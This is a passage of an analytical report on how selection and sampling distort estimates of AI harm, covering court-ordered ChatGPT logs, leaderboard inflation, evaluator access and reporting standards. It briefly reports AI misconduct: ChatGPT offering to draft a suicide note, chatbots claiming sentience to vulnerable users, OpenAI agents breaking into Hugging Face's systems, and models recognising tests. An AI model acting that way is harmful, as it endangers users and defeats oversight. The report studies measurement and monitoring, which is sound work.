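The 95% ranges show the same imbalance. The plausible number of harmful conversations runs from about 740 to 1,260 in the flagged group and from about 13 to 2,750 in the unflagged group. Even if the flagged group contained exactly 1,000 harmful conversations, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.38%. The unflagged group contributes over 90% of the variance, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty.

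Extra reviewers should therefore read unflagged conversations, even though they will find almost no harmful ones. If they read 8,000 of these instead of 2,000 and found four harmful ones, the overall estimate would still be 0.15%, but the range due to uncertainty about the unflagged group would narrow to between 0.11% and 0.23%. Reading all 10,000 flagged conversations would take more work and would not reduce this larger source of uncertainty.

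The two-group design is still better than a simple random sample of 2,500, which would contain about four harmful conversations on average and have a standard error about 50% larger. The design also shows how many harmful conversations the classifier misses. On these numbers, the classifier caught 1,000 of 1,495, or about two-thirds. A developer that reviewed only flagged conversations could not know this and would report a rate of 0.10% at most.

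### Sampling conversations in which users become unhappy

A classifier for harm needs a description of the harm, so it may overlook a problem nobody has thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts with the user's mood instead. OpenAI's models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or frustrated and judged whether ChatGPT had caused this. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

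Reading sampled conversations is a good way to find out how a system fails. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, when the user may have meant only certain cells. A reviewer who stopped reading there might have thought the code was fine, but in the next message the user reported that all the data had gone.

The rate of violations in conversations where the user's sentiment worsens can differ from the rate in all conversations. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 2% of the others. Sampling only the conversations where sentiment worsens gives a rate of 4%, but the overall rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%. It also misses more than four fifths of all violations, perhaps including some where users enjoyed flattery or were grateful for bad advice.

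Reviewers looking for examples would find twice as many per hour among the unhappy conversations as among the others. But a factor of two is too small to help much in estimating prevalence. If a developer split 2,000 reviews equally between the two groups and weighted the results correctly, the standard error would be about 23% larger than with a simple random sample of 2,000, because the other conversations, which contain most of the violations, would get too few reviews. Even the best possible split would give a standard error less than 1% smaller than the simple random sample's. In the earlier example, the flagged conversations were 200 times as likely to be harmful as the others, so reviewing them at a higher rate was worthwhile.

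The way violations were measured may explain part of the factor of two. The judging models could read the users' complaints, which make some violations easier to spot. They may have missed equally bad answers that drew no complaint, in which case the true difference between the groups is smaller.

Sheahan also tested how well different models judged conversations, using a set in which problem cases were deliberately more common than in real traffic. This gives each model enough problems to find, but it understates how much false alarms matter in real traffic. If half of the test conversations contain violations, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean conversations will be right in about 95% of its flags. In traffic where 2.2% of conversations contain a violation, only about 29% of the same judge's flags will be right. Before using such a judge to estimate prevalence,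 a developer should have people check random samples of both the conversations it flags and those it passes in real traffic.

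## Giving outsiders transcripts and results that the developer has not picked

Courts, journalists and outside evaluators mostly see an AI system's transcripts and scores after someone else has chosen them, and both developers and their critics have reasons to be selective. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about medicines and 100 of them are dangerous. Its developer could publish 50 careful answers and a critic could publish 50 dangerous ones. Every transcript would be genuine, but nobody could work out the true rate of dangerous answers, 1%, from either set or from both together.

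### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. A federal court in New York is handling the case together with similar ones from other publishers. The news organisations needed ChatGPT's logs, which only OpenAI had, to find out how often it reproduced their work for ordinary users.

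The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations in July 2025, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the news organisations accepted but kept the right to ask for more. OpenAI told its users that the 20 million were a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which leaves out business accounts.

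OpenAI then changed its position, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In October 2025 it offered to search the 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. The next day, the news organisations asked the court for the whole sample. On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider because it had raised no new facts. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

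According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang considered the logs relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's accusation that the Times had manipulated its evidence. Conversations without copied text matter too, because OpenAI's defence is fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission. Whether a use is fair depends partly on its purpose and on whether it replaces the original. A court can judge this better if it knows how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

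OpenAI had argued that a search would protect its users better. Wang replied that no case law required her to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. Stein found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. His ruling settled which conversations the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine, but did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

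### What a search could have missed

OpenAI (2025) wrote in its objection to Wang's order that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, and that the news organisations conceded this. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 conversations had anything to do with the claim.

Handing over only those conversations would leave out any relevant ones that the search missed. A search for a newspaper's name or for exact sentences will miss a close paraphrase that contains neither. Suppose 2,000 conversations are relevant and the search finds 1,200. The plaintiffs would calculate a rate of 0.006% instead of 0.01%, and they would have almost no way of discovering the error. Even if they could check the remaining conversations, only one in 25,000 would be relevant. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to read about 75,000 at random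 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. With the full sample, they can run their own searches.

National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) called the conversations OpenAI wanted to hand over "cherry-picked". This is a little unfair, since OpenAI would have selected them with a search that applied the same rule to every conversation. But OpenAI was the company being sued, and nobody else could have measured what its search missed.

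The full sample also has gaps. In May 2025, Wang had ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs, even when users asked it to (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order applied only from then on, and Wang noted OpenAI's admission that it had not kept some of its consumer conversations. The sample ends in November 2024, so many chats that users deleted before the order were probably already gone. If people who used ChatGPT to read articles they hadn't paid for were more likely to delete their chats, the sample will understate copying.

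Reports also disagree about how many conversations the sample represents. According to The AI Report, the 20 million logs were 0.5% of those preserved, which would make the total about 4 billion. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* quotes Wang as referring to "tens of billions" of stored records. The two figures may be counts of different things. The discrepancy affects the estimated number of conversations that contain copying, though not the estimated rate. At a rate of 0.01%, that number would be 400,000 out of 4 billion, or 4 million out of 40 billion.

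### The cost to users' privacy

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the 20 million people affected. The number of people is probably smaller, because some users will have more than one of the 20 million conversations in the sample, but the objection still holds. OpenAI made a similar objection in a letter to Wang, quoted by Willison (2025), arguing that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of millions of Gmail users.

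Stein relied on three protections: the plaintiffs had accepted a smaller sample, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing court order limited who could see the evidence. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their job, town and illness, so the limit on who can read the logs probably protects users more.

Cutting the sample from 120 million conversations to 20 million reduced accuracy only slightly. If 0.01% of conversations are relevant, a sample of 20 million contains about 2,000 relevant ones, which gives a margin of error of about 4% of the estimate. The margin would have been about 2% with 120 million conversations and about 20% with one million. A sample of one million would give a usable overall rate, but it might not contain a copy of any particular article, and the plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI copied particular works.

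### Transcripts chosen by critics

The Times also selected its evidence. Its complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in a 2024 court filing that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. If OpenAI is right, the examples show that the model could reproduce passages, but make it seem far more prone to do so than it was. A random sample of real conversations is much better evidence of how often ordinary users received copied text.

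In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint quoted chats in which ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice and offered to draft a suicide note. The Raines also said that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

OpenAI answered in November that the complaint contained selective portions of the chats, which needed more context. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them.

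Both accounts could be accurate. One genuine exchange in which ChatGPT's safeguards failed him is enough to show that they sometimes failed, even if ChatGPT gave 100 good replies elsewhere. Working out how ChatGPT usually responded when he talked about suicide requires knowing how many such messages there were and what happened after each one. OpenAI's count of 100 may include replies to messages that the system never flagged, and ChatGPT may have recommended help several times in one exchange, so we can't divide 100 by 377 and conclude that it recommended help about a quarter of the time.

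A neutral person could read all the flagged messages and a random sample of the others, and publish only the counts. This would keep Adam's words private and give the public a better account than either side's quotations, although the counts would still describe only one user.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and applied them to the whole collection. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

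These people were extremely heavy users. If they wrote about half of the messages themselves, they averaged roughly 10,000 each. A ChatGPT user sending 26 messages a week, the average in July 2025, would take almost eight years to write that many.

The logs are good evidence of how such conversations go, and that evidence would be difficult to get from a random sample. If one user in 10,000 had an experience like this, a researcher would have to sample about 190,000 users to find 19. The logs can't show how common the experience is, because everyone in the collection had reported harm. They also can't show that claims of sentience caused the harm. If chatbots made such claims just as often to heavy users who came to no harm, the 21.2% figure would be weak evidence that the claims were the cause.

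Comparisons within the collection are somewhat safer. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Having more messages from harmed people can't by itself explain that difference. A chatbot may become more likely to make such statements as a conversation goes on, or people may keep talking because the chatbot says it loves them. A developer could investigate this by applying the same codes to a random sample of its own long and short conversations.

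### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can select test scores just as they can select transcripts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a voting site run by LMArena. LMArena let companies privately test unreleased versions of their models, see the scores, and then choose which version to release. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

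Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each score is the model's true level plus some noise, since a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions. The best score is below some level *x* only if all ten are, so if the noise in each is independent:

**chance that the best of ten is below *x* = (chance that one version is below *x*)¹⁰**

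The left side is one half when the chance for a single version is 0.933. If the noise is normally distributed, this puts *x* at 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. The average for the best of ten versions is almost the same, at 1.54 standard deviations, and the average for the best of 27 is about 2.0.

The size of this bias in points depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the noise in an Arena score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest of ten scores would be about 10 points too high and the highest of 27 about 13. After 500 votes, the highest of ten would be about 24 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052.

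In practice the versions differ, so a company that picks the highest-scoring one is partly picking a better model. If the true differences between versions are about as large as the noise, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. New votes on the winner would remove the other half, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second.

LMArena disputed much of the paper. It said it tried to honour every company's requests for tests, and that it was not unfair to a company that chose to submit fewer. It also said that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. The first argument is about fairness between companies, not accuracy, because the best first-round scores would still be too high even if every company could test 27 versions. LMArena could also publish the number of versions each company had tested, without their scores, so that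 readers could estimate the likely inflation. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores.

Meta's release also showed that, apart from noise, a score can mislead because it belongs to a different version of the model from the one released. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which ranked second at the time, for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and tightened its own policies that month, before the paper appeared.

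The same arithmetic can inflate safety scores. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, and its developer runs ten separate tests of 1,000 prompts and publishes only the best result, the published rate will average about 1.3%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see

An evaluator who works inside a company could find transcripts and results that the company would not have chosen to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR, the non-profit that ran the developer experiments, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so the table covers the other three.

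| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | What it can't examine freely | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), within which METR sets its own priorities | Other training runs | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
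| Apollo at OpenAI | Evidence on agreed claims, models and periods | Staff whom OpenAI has not approved, and anything it withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and a large number of transcripts from training and testing | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

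Anthropic's terms come much closer to letting the evaluator choose. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

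But "customer data" presumably includes users' conversations with Claude. If so, even METR can't draw its own random sample of real conversations to check how often Claude harms people. It can usefully examine how Anthropic produced such a figure, but would have to trust the company about the conversations themselves.

At OpenAI, METR can sample from the training run but can't choose the run. This is the care-home problem of drawing a random sample from a filtered list, but "the largest run" is a clear rule and gives OpenAI less freedom than choosing a run after seeing the results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. It also states that Transluce does not have access comparable to an employee's, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

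OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can suggest people, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes, but if an employee not on the approved list comes forward, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo could partly remedy the problem by drawing 20 names at random from the list of everyone who worked on a model and publishing how many of them OpenAI let it interview.

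Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee said in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi quotes this rule in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, along with Apollo's right to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The rule protects readers against gossip, but it also lets OpenAI confirm reassuring remarks more readily than worrying ones. Apollo should therefore publish the number of refusals as well as mentioning individual cases.

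Delaying publication can bias the public record just as picking results does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible when a finding would help an attacker. But if five of ten findings are unfavourable and the company asks for a three-month delay on only those five, the public will see only favourable findings for three months. A fixed delay for every finding would avoid this.

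Even with full access, an evaluator may have more material than anyone can read. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Evaluators in this position could read a few hundred randomly chosen records themselves to estimate how much the agents had missed.

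### A random draw with a record of every exclusion

An evaluator who wants to check a published harm rate has to control the draw, and readers have to be able to see what the developer kept out of it. The procedure could work like this:

1. The developer numbers every conversation from the period in question and publishes how many there are and which groups are missing. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list later.
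2. The evaluator then generates random numbers and asks for the conversations that match. The order matters, because a developer that knew the numbers first could remove awkward conversations from the list.
3. The developer hands over every conversation drawn, or records why it has withheld one. It can't offer a replacement, since that would keep the sample at full size and hide the loss.
4. An independent reader, bound by confidentiality, examines the withheld conversations and reports only how many were harmful.

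The fourth step is necessary because even a few exclusions can make a low harm rate unreliable. Suppose the evaluator draws 2,000 conversations, the developer withholds 60, and four of the remaining 1,940 are harmful. The rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of the 60 were harmful, to 3.2%, if all of them were. If the independent reader finds two harmful conversations among the 60, the rate is 6 out of 2,000, or 0.3%. Sampling error still leaves a range of about 0.1% to 0.65%, but the exclusions no longer add to it.

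A record of exclusions does not have to reveal secrets. In March, METR (2026) published a small one in its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR counted five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. It had read the redacted passages and judged that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the redactions, rather than relying on Anthropic's alone.

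The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. At a harm rate of 0.3%, the evaluator reads more than 300 harmless private conversations for every harmful one. Reading them on the developer's premises and publishing only counts would limit the exposure. Removing names would also help, although it may make graders less accurate, as OpenAI suspected in its GPT-5.5 simulation. The evaluator can also keep the sample small, since two thousand conversations are enough to check whether the harm rate is closer to 0.3% or 3%. The news organisations needed millions because they were looking for something much rarer.

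Asking each person for permission would respect users most, but it would bring back self-selection, and most people would probably not reply. Telling users about the draw in advance and letting them opt out would lose fewer of them. If 5% opted out and harm was twice as common in their conversations as in the rest, the measured rate would be only about 5% too low, or roughly 0.29% when the true rate is 0.30%.

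## Reporting how people and conversations were selected

Most readers of a satisfaction or harm rate can't draw their own sample, so they depend on the developer's account of how it chose the users or conversations. These accounts often lack detail. For example, OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that "many employees" use the Sol model by default. The statement includes neither a number nor a total, and OpenAI employees are hardly typical users, so an outside buyer can learn almost nothing from it about how much other people will like the model.

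### Nine items a reader needs

Existing reporting guidelines for surveys and medical trials together cover nearly everything a reader needs to judge selection in an AI evaluation. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) last amended in June, sets disclosure rules for surveys. CHERRIES, a checklist that Gunther Eysenbach published in 2004, covers web surveys, and CONSORT, a set of guidelines that medical journals have used since 1996, covers randomised trials.

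| What to report | Error it exposes | Where the requirement already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Target population, with the period and the unit counted | A rate for one group passed off as a rate for everyone | Survey code |
| Sampling frame, and who is missing from it | Gaps such as users who opted out or quit | Survey code |
| Who chose the people or conversations, and how | Hand-picking by a gatekeeper | Survey code, which covers the method but not a gatekeeper's influence |
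| Exclusions, with counts and reasons | Removal of unhappy users or harmful conversations | Trial guidelines |
| Numbers invited, starting and answering | Nonresponse | Web survey checklist |
| Weighting | Over-counting of groups that are easy to reach | Survey code and web survey checklist |
| Stopping rule | Ending the study when the result looks good | Trial guidelines |
| Sponsor, and who did the work | Choices made by someone with a stake in the result | Survey code |
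| Every version and subgroup tested | Publishing the best of many results | Trial guidelines, in part |

The stopping rule is perhaps the item AI developers are least used to reporting. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models by reviewing conversations in five equal batches. After each batch, it tests the results so far for a statistically significant difference and stops as soon as it finds one. At the usual 5% threshold, it will announce a difference that doesn't exist about 14% of the time. A reader who knows only the final number of conversations can't detect this.

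Failing to disclose which subgroups were tested causes a similar problem. If a new model performs the same as the old one for each of 20 independent groups of users, the chance that at least one group shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer that publishes only that group's result will mislead readers, even if every number is correct.

### What survey standards ask for

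AAPOR's rules fit chat logs well because they also cover content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Researchers who code texts must report the unit of analysis, the dates of the material and the rules for including or excluding it. For a chatbot, reporting the unit of analysis would mean stating whether a rate is calculated per user, conversation or message.

The code requires researchers to publish the number of completed interviews with their results, but they need to supply the records for calculating a response rate only within 30 days of a request. A poll can therefore comply with the code even if its first readers cannot tell how many people did not respond. The code also does not require researchers to report their stopping rule.

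ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, sets a minimum for what any published report of a poll should include: the research company, the sponsor, the population, the sample size, the mode of interview and the dates. The response rate isn't on the list, so a report of a chatbot survey could meet this minimum without disclosing a response rate of 2%.

CHERRIES deals with nonresponse more directly by listing three rates to report. Suppose 50,000 people use a chatbot in a week, 10,000 of them see a survey, 1,000 start it and 800 finish. The view rate is 20%, the participation rate is 10% and the completion rate is 80%. A developer could truthfully advertise an 80% completion rate, although only 1.6% of the week's users finished the survey.

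### Following conversations through a trial

The CONSORT guidelines call for a flow diagram showing how many people entered a trial, how many dropped out at each stage and why. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) applies the idea to conversations with an AI system that helps patients prepare for a medical appointment.

| Stage | Control group | Visit-preparation groups |
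|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 378 | 1,579 |
| Excluded as empty or unrelated to health | 173 | 662 |
| Excluded because the person entered outside the intended route | 58 | 145 |
| Excluded because the participant was ineligible | 6 | 47 |
| Conversations analysed | 141 (37%) | 725 (46%) |
| Survey answered immediately afterwards | 79 | 381 |
| Survey answered after 14 days | 22 | 73 |

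Reporting only the 866 analysed conversations would have hidden that the researchers excluded more than half of all conversations, and a higher share in the control group (63%) than in the others (54%). Because these exclusions came after random assignment, the groups may no longer be comparable. The largest category of exclusions was empty conversations. Some will have come from people who opened the tool by mistake, and others from people who couldn't work out how to use it, whose experience belongs in any estimate of satisfaction.

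The counts also help readers interpret the later results. The 14-day survey covers only 11% of the analysed conversations. For a separate clinical review, the researchers sampled 83 of the 141 control conversations but only 189 of the other 725. Estimating an overall error rate from these 272 conversations would require weighting them, because control conversations were more than twice as likely to be reviewed.

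### Counting feedback for each user of a genomics agent

Small studies can publish this information for every participant. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, tested ClinGeX, an AI agent that helps specialists interpret genetic variants. Eleven experienced professionals used it in their own work for a month, for research purposes only, and submitted a feedback form after each completed analysis. They reported fully or partly adopting ClinGeX's conclusion in 91 of 96 forms (94.8%).

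Participants chose what to submit, so they could have left out failures. To check this, Zheng and colleagues compared the number of forms each participant submitted with the number of conversations they had on the platform. Overall, there were 96 forms for 111 conversations, a ratio of 86.5%. Four participants submitted as many forms as they had conversations, and the lowest ratio was six forms for nine conversations.

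Readers can use these numbers to calculate how much the missing feedback could change the result. If each of the other 15 conversations was a separate analysis, the true adoption rate was between 82% (91 of 111) and 95.5% (106 of 111), which is high even at the lower end. The researchers produced this evidence without reading any conversations, which protected privacy but left them unable to tell whether the 15 were failures, tests or parts of analyses that already had a form.

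The researchers call 86.5% a lower bound on coverage because one analysis could spread over several conversations. That holds only if nobody discussed two analyses in the same conversation. A participant who did so and reported only one would appear to have complete coverage. The check was also done after the fact, and would have been more convincing if the researchers had committed to it in advance.

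A larger selection probably happened before any conversation began, when specialists chose which tasks to use ClinGeX for. Each participant prepared reports on more than 500 cases a year, so the group would handle at least about 460 in a month. Even if every conversation concerned a different case, the group used ClinGeX on fewer than a quarter of its cases. The adoption rate covers only the tasks for which specialists opened the tool, and it could be lower for the rest.

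Publishing the results for every subgroup helps here too. The paper's introduction highlights time savings of more than 15 minutes in 77.3% of difficult tasks. The full results show that this was 17 of 22 tasks, and the share across all 96 tasks was 41.7%. The form defined a difficult task as one in which AI could provide substantial assistance, so the finding that ClinGeX saved the most time on difficult tasks is partly circular. Readers can see this only because the researchers published the definition.

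### What guidance for AI evaluation adds

Government bodies issued several guides to AI evaluation in 2026, but most of them concern tests of what a model can do. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It makes three recommendations that bear on selection:

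- Evaluators should state what they are measuring before they run a test, including anything they have left out.
- If they adjust a test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would expose a developer that tried ten prompts and published the best score.
- They should check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

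The second of these goes further than AAPOR's code. But the document mainly covers capability tests, and it leaves out how to evaluate a model's behavioral tendencies and how to interpret results. It describes practices that are useful for estimating how often a chatbot harms its users, but it doesn't provide a sampling method.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar approach. Its draft guide, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a section on analysing and reporting results, but it is voluntary and covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A February NIST report on statistical models separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they stand for, which is the distinction between a sample and its target population. Future Ethics,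 a research group that summarised the report, highlights its advice that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind the second accuracy figure. A statistical model can account for chance in which questions are in the benchmark, but it can't correct for differences between exam questions and what people ask a chatbot at home.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that NIST staff held with about 200 outside experts and people from more than ten federal agencies, and on their review of 87 papers. Participants said that monitoring lacks trusted standards and that developers often don't know who their users are. One warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Another pointed out that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This is also a form of selection, because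 journalists are more likely to report a dramatic failure than a common one.

These are workshop participants' opinions, and nobody measured how often each problem occurs. Rao and colleagues set out to list the gaps and did not propose a reporting standard to fill them. NIST's latest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. That flexibility suits a field with many kinds of systems, but it lets each organisation decide how much to report about its sample.

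The most specific new rules come from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). Since June, it has required researchers who use AI to collect or process data to report what the AI did and how people checked its work. It also says that AI-generated answers do not come from participants and that nobody should call a collection of them a poll. Under these rules, a developer that asked a language model to play 1,000 customers could not call the results a survey.

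### Two claims from system cards

Developers make many of their safety claims in the system cards they publish with new models. The table compares two system cards from late 2026 with the list of nine items. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, that the model "responds more safely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from production" and to requests from human testers trying to make it misbehave.

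The second claim comes from Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. People used the model for demanding scientific tasks in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. The claim is about people using the model in an organised exercise, which differs from everyday use.

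The marks refer only to each claim's own wording. The full cards may contain some of the missing items, but AAPOR expects researchers to make a reasonable effort to ensure that readers don't have to search through several documents.

| Item | OpenAI's claim | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Partly: "challenging" requests, with no period or definition | Missing: no statement of whom the participants represent |
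| Sampling frame | Partly: production traffic and testers' requests | Missing |
| Who chose, and how | Missing | Missing |
| Exclusions | Missing | Missing |
| Numbers invited and answering | Missing | Partly: 16 participants in each scenario, but no number invited |
| Weighting | Missing: no balance between the two kinds of request | Not needed for a simple count |
| Stopping rule | Missing | Missing |
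| Sponsor | Disclosed: OpenAI reports on its own model | Disclosed: Anthropic reports on its own model |
| Versions and subgroups | Partly: names the two models compared | Partly: reports both scenarios separately |

The phrase "drawn from production" is easy to misread. It shows that real users wrote the requests, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. But because the requests are also "challenging", they can't be a random sample of what users ask. A version that stays within the evidence would be:

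*On a set of difficult requests taken from real use and from adversarial testers, GPT-6 Astra gave safe replies more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show how often either model gives unsafe replies in ordinary use.*

Anthropic's claim has the advantage of giving its counts. If the 16 bacteriophage participants were a random sample of similar experts, 13 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater, since the same exercise involved teams, and colleagues who have worked together are likely to give similar answers. The participants were also guessing what would have happened without the model, which the developers in METR's first experiment did badly. The claim could read:

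*In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 and 14 of them believed that they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. These are their own estimates, and the participants may not be typical of other scientists.*

Both companies sometimes word their claims more carefully. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 introduces its alignment results with the words "In tests of its behavior", which makes clear that they are not observations of real use. This distinction matters because newer models can often recognise a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal workings largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, although the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour. According to the OpenAI card that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

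A summary can preserve a careful description of the sample. OpenAI described the coding tasks it replayed through GPT-6 Astra as internal. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary for business readers, kept the word "internal", so its readers can tell that the halving of serious flags was not measured in public use.

OpenAI has added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, so it doesn't need to sample tasks for monitoring. It could now improve its reporting by publishing the number of tasks, the number flagged, the share of flags that human reviewers confirmed, and the results of a random check of unflagged tasks.

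### What the law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, prohibits a business from implying that the customer reviews on its website are most or all of those it received if it has withheld some because they are negative. The rule also prohibits using unfounded legal threats or intimidation to prevent or remove a negative review. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

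The ban on holding back reviews applies only to reviews that customers have submitted. Meriton, the hotel company that blocked review invitations to guests it expected to complain, did not need to hide any reviews because those guests never wrote them. A US company that did the same might still break the general law against deceptive business practices, but the review rule would not require it to invite a representative group of customers.

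The rule also covers only reviews published where other consumers can see them, so it doesn't apply to thumbs-up ratings a developer collects privately. If the developer advertises that 95% of ratings are positive, the general law against deception applies, but nothing requires the developer to say how many conversations went unrated.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, by actively and systematically collecting and analysing data on how they perform throughout their lifetime. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed during 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

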